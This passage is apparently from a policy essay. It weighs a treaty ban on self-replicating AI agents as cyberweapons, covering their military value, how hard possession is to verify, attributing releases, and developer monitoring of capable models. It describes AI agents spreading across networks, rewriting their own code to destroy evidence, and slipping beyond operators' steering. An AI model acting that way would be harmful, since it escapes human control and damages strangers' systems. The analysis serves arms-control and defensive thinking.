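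The military value of a self-copying agent should be judged against that of an agent that does not copy itself. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 used an AI agent for most of the work, and its operators did not need it to copy itself. They could also choose targets and stop, which a commander would normally want. The Toronto worm also spread slowly enough for an alert defender to notice. Self-copying therefore seems to add little for most missions, but a lot for attacks on closed networks. Stuxnet, for example, reached machines that no operator could steer it to. Armies would give up less under a ban that exempted closed networks, but a state could then keep the weapon and say that it was only for those networks.

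Checking compliance is the weakest point of a ban on AI agents as weapons. A germ weapons programme needs fermenters, test ranges and thousands of staff, whereas an agent and the model that runs it fit on a portable drive. Shorter projects are also less likely to be discovered. If outsiders have a 10 per cent chance of discovering a secret programme each year, they have an 83 per cent chance of discovering one that lasts 17 years, as the Soviet germ programme did. At the same rate, they have only about a 5 per cent chance of discovering a team that builds an agent in six months.

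The use of a self-spreading agent is much easier to detect than its possession, because the agent leaves copies on strangers' computers. Symantec could trace Stuxnet's spread without any government's permission. Identifying who released a worm is harder. Britain and the United States took almost eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya. Open-weight models will add to the possible suspects, because attacks that once required a skilled state team may no longer require one. An agent that rewrites its own code could also destroy some of the evidence. Still, eight months is much shorter than the 13 years Russia took to admit what had happened in Sverdlovsk.

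A university group built the Toronto worm with a free model, which suggests that many people could make such weapons. The best evidence that makers could stay few is that the most capable attackers in Palisade's tests included models that only their developers can run. Those companies can watch for customers who try to build worms and cut them off, which keeps the strongest agents under the control of a few companies for as long as downloadable models lag behind. A treaty could make that supervision compulsory, much as members of the Biological Weapons Convention must forbid germ weapons on their own territory, but it would not stop a criminal from using a weaker model.

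Like biological weapons, AI agents can endanger their user, which gives states a reason to keep a ban, but AI agents are easier to make and hide. Restraint among the major powers seems possible, but a ban would also need defences against people who ignored it, since universal compliance seems impossible.

### Evidence that a ban could hold

Armed forces could produce the most useful evidence by giving one team self-copying agents and another team agents that stay under their operators' control, then setting both the same targets on closed test networks. If the second team did nearly as well, the armed forces would lose little under a ban. The results would probably stay secret, but a government that believed them could still act publicly, as Nixon did when he renounced germ weapons three years before the treaty banning them. The United States could start by extending its directive on autonomous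 weapons to cyber capabilities and ruling out agents that copy themselves onto unapproved machines. Such a promise from a country able to build these agents would mean more than votes for a ban from many countries that aren't trying to build them.

Governments could also test how well they can check one another. Laboratories in several countries could hide 30 harmless imitation projects among their ordinary research, and inspectors with access to cloud companies' records would try to find them. If the inspectors found 25 and made few false accusations, the objection about hidden programmes would be much weaker. If they found only three, negotiators would do better to write a treaty that covers use but not possession. In a second exercise, governments could release harmless, marked software on a test network and ask investigators from rival countries to trace it separately. Agreement between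 American and Chinese investigators would be especially valuable, since a state accused of a real release will deny it.

The mine ban has lost five members, and it will soon become clearer whether other states follow them. A ban on self-spreading agents would face its main test the first time a state released one. If the other states punished the violator, helped the victims and kept to the ban themselves, that would be strong evidence that the ban could last. Other states would have good reason to build the same weapon if the violator gained from the attack, suffered little damage at home and faced only expressions of regret.
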